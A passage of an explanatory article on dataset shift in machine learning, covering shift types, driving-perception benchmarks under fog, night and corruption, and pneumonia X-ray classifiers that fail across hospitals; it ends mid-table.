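# Dataset shift and the reliability of deployed machine-learning perception and control

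## What dataset shift is and why a test score depends on it

Dataset shift, also called distribution shift, is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. The problem arises wherever a learned component steers a machine or informs a decision, such as a camera system that detects pedestrians, a program that reads chest X-rays or a controller that lands an aircraft. In most such cases nobody can prove the component correct for every possible input, so developers measure how often it is right on a sample and infer how often it will be right later. Dataset shift can make this inference wrong without anyone noticing, because the component still produces answers in the usual form, often with high confidence.

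The term comes from the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference. The editors observed that textbook methods assume data have the same distribution in training and in use, but that probably any analysis of real data departs from this assumption. Their example is a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, during which the spam changes. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey adds the example of a company that developed pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for use with other cameras. Statisticians had known about some of these failures for decades, particularly in surveys that miss part of a population.

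### What a held-out test measures

A supervised model f takes an input x, say a camera frame, and returns an answer. Each frame also has a correct answer y, here "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every pairing of frame and correct answer. A simple loss function L(y, f(x)) is 0 where the model is right and 1 where it is wrong, and the expected loss over the whole distribution is what statisticians call the risk:

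R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], taken over pairs (x, y) from P(x, y)

With this loss, the risk is the probability of an error. Nobody can compute it, because that would require every frame the camera will ever record. As the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, practitioners instead use the empirical risk, the average loss over the labelled examples they have. They hold some examples back from training to test the model, because it may do well on its training examples merely by memorizing their labels.

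If the held-out examples are independent draws from P(x, y), their average loss equals the risk in expectation, and the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. On 10,000 independent frames, a detector with a true accuracy of 97% will usually score within a few tenths of a point of 97% (the standard error is 0.17 points). Successive frames of one video are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger in practice, but the score still estimates the true accuracy.

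The calculation holds only if the inputs in use come from the same P(x, y). If they come from another distribution, the test still accurately estimates the risk under the old distribution, but not the risk in use. More test data from the old distribution make that estimate more precise without correcting this error. The same textbook chapter describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and, because real annotated images were expensive, added synthetic ones from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from that engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The chapter doesn't name the company or give any figures, so the story illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

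### One detector, two averages

A worked example needs no change in the kind of image at all. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 99% of day frames and 80% of night frames, and let q be the share of night frames. Its overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × 0.99 + q × 0.80 = 0.99 − 0.19q

The detector scores 97.1% on a test set with 10% night frames. A delivery firm then runs the car on a schedule with 50% night driving, and the detector's accuracy falls to 89.5%. Wrong frames rise from 29 to 105 per thousand, although neither the detector nor the difficulty of any single frame has changed.

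Even in the original test, 20 of the 29 errors per thousand frames came from the one frame in ten recorded at night, but the single average did not show this. If developers report day and night accuracy separately, anyone can recompute the score for another mix. The recomputed score is reliable only if night conditions in use resemble those in the test. If the test nights were all on lit city streets, the 80% does not apply to an unlit country road. The test must also include night frames, since one collected only by day would have given 99% and no information about accuracy at night.

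Storkey calls this pattern mixture component shift: the data come from several sources, each source keeps its own characteristics, and only their proportions change.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and classes y can always be written as either P(x) P(y|x) or P(y) P(x|y). P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) gives the correct answer for a given input. P(y) is the frequency of each class, and P(x|y) describes what members of a class look like. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose between the two forms by the direction of causation. In their account, a customer's behaviour determines whether there is card fraud, so P(x) P(y|x) is the natural form for fraud detection. In medical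 diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so P(y) P(x|y) fits better. The choice matters because a change in the world will often alter only one factor.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (or covariates), P(x), changes, but P(y|x) stays the same. The standard example is a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

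Such a change can do harm even though the correct answer for each input stays the same. Storkey argues that it would not affect the predictions of a model that had captured P(y|x) exactly. A smoker's risk of lung cancer, given his habits, does not depend on how many other people smoke. But real models are approximations, and they approximate best where the training data were plentiful. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, may be accurate over the stretch that supplied most of the points and inaccurate elsewhere. One remedy, importance weighting, gives training examples more weight the more common their kind is in use. As in the day and night example, some inputs are also harder than others, and a larger share of them lowers the average score even for the best possible model.

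Label shift is the reverse case: P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. A car moves from a motorway to the streets around a school, and pedestrians appear in far more of its frames, though each of them looks as pedestrians always did. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single measurement x. In one class its values centre on 1.5 and in the other on −1.5, both with a normal distribution of variance 0.5. When the two classes are equally common, the best dividing line is at 0. When the upper class makes up 80% of cases, the line should move to the point where the weighted densities are equal:

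x = −0.5 × ln(0.8/0.2) / (2 × 1.5) ≈ −0.23

A classifier that keeps its line at 0 still errs in about 1.7% of cases, exactly as before, while the best attainable error has dropped to about 1.3%. So an unchanged score does not show that the distribution is unchanged. (The equality is a product of the symmetry in this example. A detector that misses pedestrians more often than it raises false alarms would see its score fall near the school.)

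Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the correct answer for a given input. Suppose an engineering team used to label a person wheeling a bicycle as a cyclist and now labels the same person as a pedestrian. The old answer is now wrong, even though the image is identical. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme example of a cat and dog classifier. If all the labels swapped overnight while the distribution of pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Detecting a pure concept shift therefore requires fresh labels or some other evidence of the right answer. According to the chapter, such extreme swaps are rare in practice, and the task usually drifts slowly.

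A novel class is a kind of object or event that had no label in training. If electric scooters appear on the streets after engineers have collected their data, a classifier with a fixed list of road users has no correct label for them and will assign one of the old labels unless it can abstain.

These kinds of shift can overlap. If each image has exactly one correct label, the extra pedestrians near the school change both P(y) and P(x) but not P(y|x), so the event counts as both label shift and covariate shift. P(x) and P(y|x) can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that combination aside because they considered it rare and, in 2012, impossible to solve. The claim that it is rare seems doubtful for vehicles. If an owner takes a car from the United States to the United Kingdom, it will record different traffic and road layouts, which changes P(x). The correct lane in a picture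 of an empty two-way road also switches sides, which changes P(y|x).

### Different names for the same shifts

Researchers have not agreed on these terms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found at least six names for dataset shift itself, among them "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fractures between data". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Most authors required P(y|x) to stay fixed, but one paper required it to change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed their own terms, but usage still varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the usual formula for label shift but illustrates it with a diagram in which a new class appears and moves the boundaries. It then groups label and concept shift together as "semantic shift".

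| Usage from here on | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Hodge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Covariate shift, only where inputs cause the label | Covariate shift |
| Label shift | Prior probability shift, only where the label causes the inputs | Label shift |
| Novel class | No separate term | Label shift |
| Concept shift | Concept shift, with the other factor held fixed | Concept shift |

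The York usage is defensible, since a class's rise from zero to some positive frequency is formally a change in P(y). But a separate term is useful in practice because the remedies differ. If a known class becomes more common, developers can estimate its new frequency from the model's outputs and adjust for it. The standard method assumes that the new data contain only classes present in training, and a scooter that never had a label violates that assumption.

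An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike those in the training distribution, such as a frame from a camera with mud on its lens. Dataset shift is a property of many inputs taken together, so it can occur without any OOD inputs. When the share of night frames rises from 10% to 50%, for example, every frame may still resemble frames in the training set. Checking each frame separately could then reveal nothing unusual, even though the error rate more than triples.

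### What causes a shift

Hodge and colleagues list overlapping causes under each kind of shift, which reduce to roughly five. First, sensors and the software around them develop faults. For example, a camera may blur, a worn mounting may vibrate, or one module may report temperature in Celsius to another that uses Fahrenheit. Second, the environment changes, as when rain or fog exceeds the maximum that designers anticipated. Third, sampling bias leaves some conditions over-represented in the data and others scarce or absent, often because those were too dangerous or expensive to record. Fourth, people switch a system to another operating domain, as with the imported car. Finally, a system can have new interactions or take on a new function. For example, a hospital robot that moves from working among medical staff to working among patients in the same corridors encounters different behaviour.

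Knowing the cause of a shift is not enough to identify its kind. The York review classifies the temperature fault as covariate shift, but a reading of 30 means a warm day in Celsius and frost in Fahrenheit. If the system has to judge whether the road may be icy, the change of unit changes the correct answer for the input "30", which is concept shift by the formula. Storkey puts changes of units and lighting in a separate category, domain shift, in which the scene and its correct answer stay the same and only the mapping from scene to measurement changes.

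Sampling bias can cause different kinds of shift, depending on how training examples are selected. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe selection with a variable s that equals 1 when an example enters the training set. If s is independent of both the input x and the class y, the sample is smaller but there is no shift. If s depends only on x, as when test crews stay indoors in heavy rain, covariate shift can follow. If s depends only on y, as when engineers keep every frame with a pedestrian and discard most of the empty ones, label shift can follow. If s depends on both, any of the shifts can result. Engineers may deliberately discard the empty frames to save computation on the common class. Storkey treats this as dataset shift by design and notes that it is comparatively easy to correct, since the engineers know the bias they introduced.

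### From the sensor to the brakes

In an autonomous vehicle, other components use a learned model's output. Hodge and colleagues divide such a system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors encode the surroundings as data, and perception components use the data to identify objects and their positions, such as a pedestrian twenty metres ahead. Planning components predict how the scene may develop and choose a course, which low-level controllers carry out through the steering and brakes. Perception, planning or both can use learned models.

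An error made early in this sequence is passed to the later stages as if it were correct. If perception misses the pedestrian at night, the planner and controller still work as designed, but the planner chooses a speed suited to an empty road and the controller holds that speed accurately.

Accuracy and safety are different measures, and Hodge and colleagues object to papers that treat them as one. They point out that being right 99% of the time does not guarantee safety, since failures in the remaining 1% can be enough to cause serious hazards. A hundred wrong frames scattered over an hour may have no effect on a car's path, while a few dozen in a row may be fatal if someone is on the crossing. Hodge and colleagues also make clear that an out-of-distribution (OOD) input need not be dangerous. A car can pass an unfamiliar object and drive on safely, but there is no evidence that the situation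 is safe because the tests did not cover it.

### Inside the stated conditions, outside the learned ones

Engineers set the boundary of that evidence in advance by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. Claims of safety hold only within the ODD. The same limit applies to the safety cases that developers build on those claims, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

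The ODD and the training distribution do not coincide, and Hodge and colleagues use a diagram of nested regions to explain why. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. The ODD, C, lies inside W and would be as large as W only for a vehicle meant to drive anywhere, in any conditions. M, inside C, is the part of the ODD that the model covers, but it contains patches, marked B, where the model is still unreliable.

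The paper places three traffic signs on this map. A Chinese sign lies outside C for a car developed for the European market, and the developers never claimed that the car could read it. A rare European sign lies inside C, but the model may not have learned it if only a handful of training images contained it. The sign would then fall in the gap between C and M. A third sign may fall in B because the developers chose the training settings that gave the highest overall score, and those settings happened to leave this sign unlearned.

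A held-out test can reveal a patch of type B if the test set has enough images of the sign and the developers check the results for each sign separately. It is much less likely to reveal the gap between C and M. If developers split one collection of images into training and test sets, anything missing from the collection is missing from both, so the score doesn't measure performance on it. Independent test data help to the extent that they were collected differently.

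Checking against the ODD does not solve this problem either. Engineers can specify rainfall, road type and speed, and a car can often measure them, but the border of M has no such description. A car may be on a dry European road in daylight, below its speed limit and within every condition its makers stated, and still approach a sign that its classifier has not learned. Developers therefore add runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the learned model can still be relied on.

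## Measured losses when cameras and lidar meet new conditions

To measure how much a shift lowers performance, researchers test a trained model on held-out data from the collection it was trained on, then on data from elsewhere with the same list of classes. The second score is usually lower. Some of the difference may come from the shift and some from images that would be harder for any model, so a good experiment has to separate the two.

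### A second ImageNet

Researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a second test set that matched the original. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and, like the original team, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the named class. When they ran dozens of published models on 10,000 of the new photographs, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

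Chance can't explain this, because the sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point. Another suspect was the habit of comparing models on the same test images year after year, which might favour models that happen to suit those images. In that case the newest models should have lost the most. They actually lost slightly less than the older ones, along a line that the team fitted to all the models (in percent):

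new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The remaining explanation is a difference between the two sets of photographs, which a small change in selection can produce. For the main test, the team chose photographs that workers had selected about as often as the originals (73% of the time on average, against 71%). For another version, it chose the photographs that workers had selected most often, 93% of the time on average, and the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Both versions came from the same pool and had correct labels, but average accuracy on them differed by about 14 points. A change in how people filter images can therefore lower accuracy by as much as several years of research had raised it, even when the camera and weather stay the same.

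### Artificial corruption and natural shifts

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test for networks trained only on clean images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each at five severities. For each kind, a network's score is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over the 15 kinds, and is 100% for AlexNet by definition.

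ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, made fewer errors on corrupted images because it made fewer errors on all images. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, and its error on clean images was also much lower than AlexNet's, at 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption added, ResNet-50's score was 105% of AlexNet's, meaning that corruption increased the error of both networks by about the same amount.

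Artificial corruptions let researchers vary one thing at a time, but a model that resists them may still fail under a natural shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore assembled ten datasets in which the shift came from real differences between cameras, hospitals, regions or users. Performance dropped on all ten. In detecting tumour in patches of tissue, accuracy fell from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% on a hospital that supplied no training images.

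Koh and colleagues used images of wheat fields to separate the effect of dataset shift from the difficulty of the images. A detector trained on European fields did worse on North American ones, but wheat heads are harder to pick out where wheat grows densely, and a detector trained anywhere might do poorly there. The researchers therefore trained a second detector on a mixture of both regions and tested both detectors on the same North American images. The mixed detector scored 63.3% and the European one 49.6%, a 13.7-point gap that can't be due to harder images.

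WILDS includes only datasets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance, so it cannot be used to estimate how often shifts do damage. Koh and colleagues also describe several natural shifts that they left out because performance barely changed, including one involving driving at night.

### Fog, night, rain and snow on the road

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides the most direct evidence for road cameras. It contains about 1,000 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, selected from recordings made while driving around Switzerland. Annotators gave almost every pixel one of 19 labels, such as road, car or person. The usual score for this task is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators gave to the class, divided by the number that either gave to it. The overall score is the mean over the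 19 classes.

Sakaridis and colleagues took networks that other teams had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street scenes in good weather, and ran them on the new images. They also trained the same designs on ACDC itself. For one widely used network, DeepLabv3+, the mean IoU in percent was:

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear, daytime) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
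| ACDC (all four conditions) | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |

As with the wheat fields, the scores of another network, HRNet, can be used to separate the loss due to unfamiliar conditions from the loss due to harder images. Trained only on Cityscapes, HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes and 35.3% on ACDC, a loss of 45 points. Trained on both collections, it scored 74.8% on ACDC. Including bad conditions in the training data therefore recovered about 40 of the 45 points, and the remaining five or six may be due to images that are harder to read. The joint training did not lower the score in clear weather, which was 81.2%.

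These losses are probably larger than those on an average wet day, because the team wanted a large shift and kept only video with intense fog, rain or snow. Cityscapes was also recorded in other cities with another camera, so some of the loss comes from place and equipment, and the published scores don't separate this from the effect of weather.

The networks' confidence values did not reliably identify the unreadable parts of an image, even after training on the same conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues marked the pixels that a person could not identify from the bad-weather image alone, and scored networks on whether they assigned low confidence to those pixels. After training on ACDC, DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8% with its own confidence values and 70.0% with full confidence assumed at every pixel.

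In a night-time test that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS, accuracy was higher on the shifted images. They used BDD100K, a large American driving collection, and a network that predicted only whether each of nine kinds of object appeared anywhere in the image. Accuracy was 87.1% on a mixture of day and other images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the task, because noticing tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a car in the dark. The training data probably mattered as well. About half of the training images were taken outside daytime, so the shift changed only the proportions, whereas Cityscapes had no night images. Interpreting a figure for accuracy at night therefore requires knowing the task and the mix of training images.

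### Corrupting lidar and camera together

Many autonomous vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Detectors combine these points with camera images to place three-dimensional boxes around objects. In 2023 Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for the two sensors and applied them to existing driving datasets to create the benchmarks KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, according to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They corrupted only the validation data (*RoboFusion*, 2024), so the benchmarks test detectors on corruptions absent from the training data. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a similar tool, with several severity levels, for detectors that fuse lidar and camera data.

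Researchers still use these tests for current designs. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) applies all 27 corruptions to detectors that draw on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on very broad data. Its KITTI-C score counts only cars, at the benchmark's moderate level of difficulty, so a good result would not show that the detector finds pedestrians in fog. The nuScenes-C score averages over ten classes, which can hide poor performance on one of them.

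Simulated weather also has to resemble real weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses simulated rain, fog and strong sunlight from KITTI-C together with DENSE, a dataset from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. DENSE contains real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, and some samples from a fog chamber. Real fog is the better test, but teams have to find it, and they can't record the identical scene with and without it. Corruption benchmarks allow that comparison but are less realistic.

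The ImageNet-C and ACDC figures describe networks from 2021 and earlier. They show how much performance can drop when training data lack a condition, but they are not estimates for a detector built in 2026, which may have trained on far more data from night and bad weather.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight line in the ImageNet experiment raised the hope that developers could predict accuracy under a shift. Older theory shows only that the change in accuracy can't exceed a measure of distance between the two distributions. For the earlier pedestrian detector, the distance between the mixtures with 10% and 50% night frames is 0.4, so under this limit accuracy could fall by up to 40 points. It actually fell by 7.6 points.

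In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data like the training data (in-distribution) against its accuracy on data from different conditions (out-of-distribution). The points often lay close to a straight line. R², which measures the fit and equals 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for ImageNet and its replica, 0.990 for small photographs with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. In the cases they examined closely, longer training, more data of the same kind or a change in model size moved a model along the same line.

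The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which stretches the ends so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Recht and colleagues had already sketched why such a line might arise. Suppose each model j has a single skill s_j, and the difficulty of images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the test set gives

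accuracy of model j = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, which undoes Φ, accuracy rises linearly with skill on both test sets, so the two accuracies lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Recht and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, but it shows that the line depends on one number describing how good a model is in both conditions.

Accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data for the tumour images. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The relationship also failed for some artificial corruptions, most clearly for added Gaussian noise. ACDC has a similar case for driving. Of the four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC, HRNet scored highest, at 75.0%. When the same four designs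 were trained only on Cityscapes, HRNet scored lowest, at 35.3%, while the older RefineNet scored 43.7%. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet had enough capacity to fit the peculiarities of Cityscapes.

In some cases the line slopes downward, meaning that models with higher accuracy in distribution have lower accuracy out of distribution. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects published examples, including three language benchmarks and a subset of a standard image collection, and argues that severe shifts tend to produce this pattern. The likely cause is that a model gains accuracy from a cue that works in the training data but misleads elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers produce the effect on purpose. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit gives a weak hint about which digit it is,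 and the researchers add wrong labels to the training data. With few wrong labels, the two accuracies rise together, but with many, the models that do better in distribution do worse on a test set where the colour hint is weaker. In a satellite-image experiment, the two accuracies still rose together when the researchers stopped training before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

A team can use the line only if it has already tested many models on labelled images from the new conditions. It can then estimate how another model will do there from that model's ordinary test score. By the ImageNet fit, a model at 80% should score about 68.6% on the new photographs. But each shift has its own line, and nobody can know its height or slope in advance. A team that has never collected labelled images in snow has no line for snow, and the ImageNet line would not have helped predict HRNet's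 loss of 45 points. The fit also describes average accuracy, so it doesn't show how well a model will detect a rare class, such as a person lying in the road.

A newer approach estimates accuracy without labels by measuring how often several models trained for the same task agree. If they disagree about many images, at least some of them must be wrong. The original theory requires well-calibrated confidence, which a shift tends to destroy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict performance, reports that agreement still worked in two cases where calibration had failed. The rank correlation between predicted and true performance was 0.926 for one set of images and 0.979 for the other. A high rank correlation means that the method put the cases in nearly the right order, which is useful for choosing a model. It doesn't establish that a predicted accuracy of 95% is correct,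 and models that share a weakness will agree on the same wrong answer.

### Reweighting an existing test

Importance weighting, which can rebalance training data, can also correct a test score when the conditions in use appeared in the test in other proportions. The method goes back to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs in the test and q(x) the distribution in use. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both. The expected loss in use is the sum, over all inputs and answers, of

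L(y, f(x)) × q(x) × P(y|x)

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) changes nothing, provided that p(x) is not zero:

L(y, f(x)) × [q(x)/p(x)] × p(x) × P(y|x)

The product of the last two factors is the test distribution, so the expected loss in use equals the expected test loss when each example is weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

For the pedestrian detector, the test has 10% night frames and the deployment 50%. A day frame gets the weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a night frame 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a test of 1,000 frames, the detector gets about 9 of the 900 day frames wrong and 20 of the 100 night frames. The weighted error rate is

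(9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 ≈ 10.5%

This matches the error rate calculated earlier for the deployment.

The correction makes the estimate less certain, because half of it now rests on 100 frames. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The 1,000 test frames are as informative as about 360 frames recorded at the new mix. Even that estimate is too high, because the rule assumes that results vary equally by day and by night, and the detector's results vary far more at night. The standard error is about 2.0 points, against 1.0 for 1,000 frames from the deployment, so the test is only as informative as about 230 deployment frames.

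Now suppose that 5% of the frames in use show fog and the test contains none. For a foggy frame p(x) is zero, so the weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined, and the weighted test measures errors only on the other 95% of frames. If the error rate on those frames is 10%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9.5%, if the detector never fails in fog, to 14.5%, if it always does. One foggy frame among the 1,000 in the test would barely help, because it would get a weight of 50, and the detector's result on that frame alone would change the estimated error rate by five points.

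The weights are also harder to estimate in practice than in this example, because real images differ in thousands of ways and a team must first decide which differences to count.

### What the remedies gain

The obvious remedy is to collect data in the missing conditions. ACDC gives a rare comparison of this with the cheaper alternatives, using one network design, DeepLabv2, throughout:

| Training | Mean IoU on ACDC (%) |
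|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 38.0 |
| Cityscapes plus unlabelled ACDC images, worst of eight methods | 32.7 |
| Cityscapes plus unlabelled ACDC images, best of eight methods | 45.7 |
| 100 labelled ACDC images | 47.1 |
| 200 labelled ACDC images | 49.3 |
| 1,600 labelled ACDC images | 55.3 |

The second and third rows show results for unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a developer has labelled data from the old conditions and only unlabelled data from the new ones. Six of the eight methods left the network worse than before. The best method alters labelled clear-weather images so that their overall appearance resembles the bad-weather images, then trains on the result. It gained 7.7 points, less than the 9.1 points from labelling 100 images. But labelling took annotators an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 330 hours for 100 images and more than 5,000 for 1,600.

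Training on more varied data can also help in conditions that the new data do not contain. A DeepLabv3+ network trained only on ACDC's rain images scored 65.2% in fog, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on fog images and 45.7% for the Cityscapes network. Some of that gain may come from the Swiss roads and the camera, which the rain and fog images share. The gap was larger at night, where the best network without night training scored 46.0% and one trained on night images scored 59.2%.

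Driving companies now collect this kind of data routinely. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel" in which software flags likely mistakes in the field, annotators relabel those cases, and developers retrain and redeploy the model. The loop should work well for mistakes that some part of the system detects, but a pedestrian whom every component misses won't be flagged.

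Augmentation, which alters existing training images, is much cheaper but improves accuracy less. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which discourages a network from relying on texture, cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%. Standardizing image contrast instead cut it to 74.5%. A larger and newer network, ResNeXt-101, reached 62.2% without special training images. Augmentation also depends on anticipating how new images will differ. Earlier studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich review found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

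Training algorithms designed for dataset shift have done worse than theory predicted. Koh and colleagues tested three on WILDS: one that makes a network's internal features statistically similar across hospitals or cameras, one that learns features for which the same classifier is best everywhere, and one that minimizes the loss on the worst group. On a dataset of online comments, which had every group in its training data, the third method raised the worst group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other datasets, the three methods did little or no better than ordinary training, and often did worse. In the tumour task, their accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 59.5% to 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for the ordinary model.

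A last option is test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts itself during operation. For example, a network can use the frames it is currently receiving to recompute the averages with which it normalizes its inputs. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument in favour of this approach, that benchmarks like ImageNet-C treat the corruption in every image as new, even when the model has met it many times. A car that has driven through fog for ten minutes has thousands of foggy frames to learn from, and a benchmark that ignores them probably understates what the car could do.

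The argument is reasonable, but those frames have no labels, and the ACDC results show that adaptation without labels can easily go wrong. The eight methods there also had access to a full set of bad-weather images before testing, an advantage that a car on the road lacks. And a model that changes in use differs somewhat from the one its developers tested, so they need evidence about the adaptation procedure as well as the original network.

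## Chest X-ray classifiers moved between hospitals

A hospital that buys a program for reading chest X-rays usually relies on a test the developers ran elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues investigated how far such a test can be trusted. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network run by Indiana University.

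The share of X-rays labeled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The gap is partly due to differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The gap is also partly due to labeling. Both NIH and Mount Sinai used software to derive labels from radiologists' reports, but the Mount Sinai software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The same image could therefore be labeled positive at one hospital and negative at the other, which is concept shift in addition to label shift.

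Zech and colleagues trained the same network design, DenseNet-121, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. They split the images from these two hospitals by patient, so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. They used the Indiana images only for testing. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

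| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Label shift alone cannot explain this, because if pneumonia looked the same everywhere and only its frequency changed, the distribution of scores within each class would stay the same, and so would the AUC. The images, the patients or the meaning of the labels must have changed too. The smaller differences in Indiana were not significant for these two networks, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real loss.

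### How a hospital's marks become a shortcut

Zech and colleagues tested the network trained on both hospitals' images. Its AUC was 0.931 on a mixture of images from the two hospitals, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when they tested the same images one hospital at a time. The AUC was higher on the mixture because many pairs of images in it could be ranked correctly by hospital alone.

If the mixed test set matched each hospital's overall pneumonia rate, about 92% of its pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of its X-rays without pneumonia. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If we pair each pneumonia X-ray with each X-ray without pneumonia, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in about 74% of pairs (0.92 × 0.80), and the program ranks these correctly. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital,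 and guessing gets half of those right. The AUC, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly, is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model and obtained 0.861.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can distinguish the hospitals' images. The team trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression may have left traces across the whole image.

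A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors. When a third of the Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia and almost none of the NIH patients do, giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score reduces those errors. It also improves the score on the held-out test, because the test images come from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, the marks on the images are different, so the association learned in training no longer helps.

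To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
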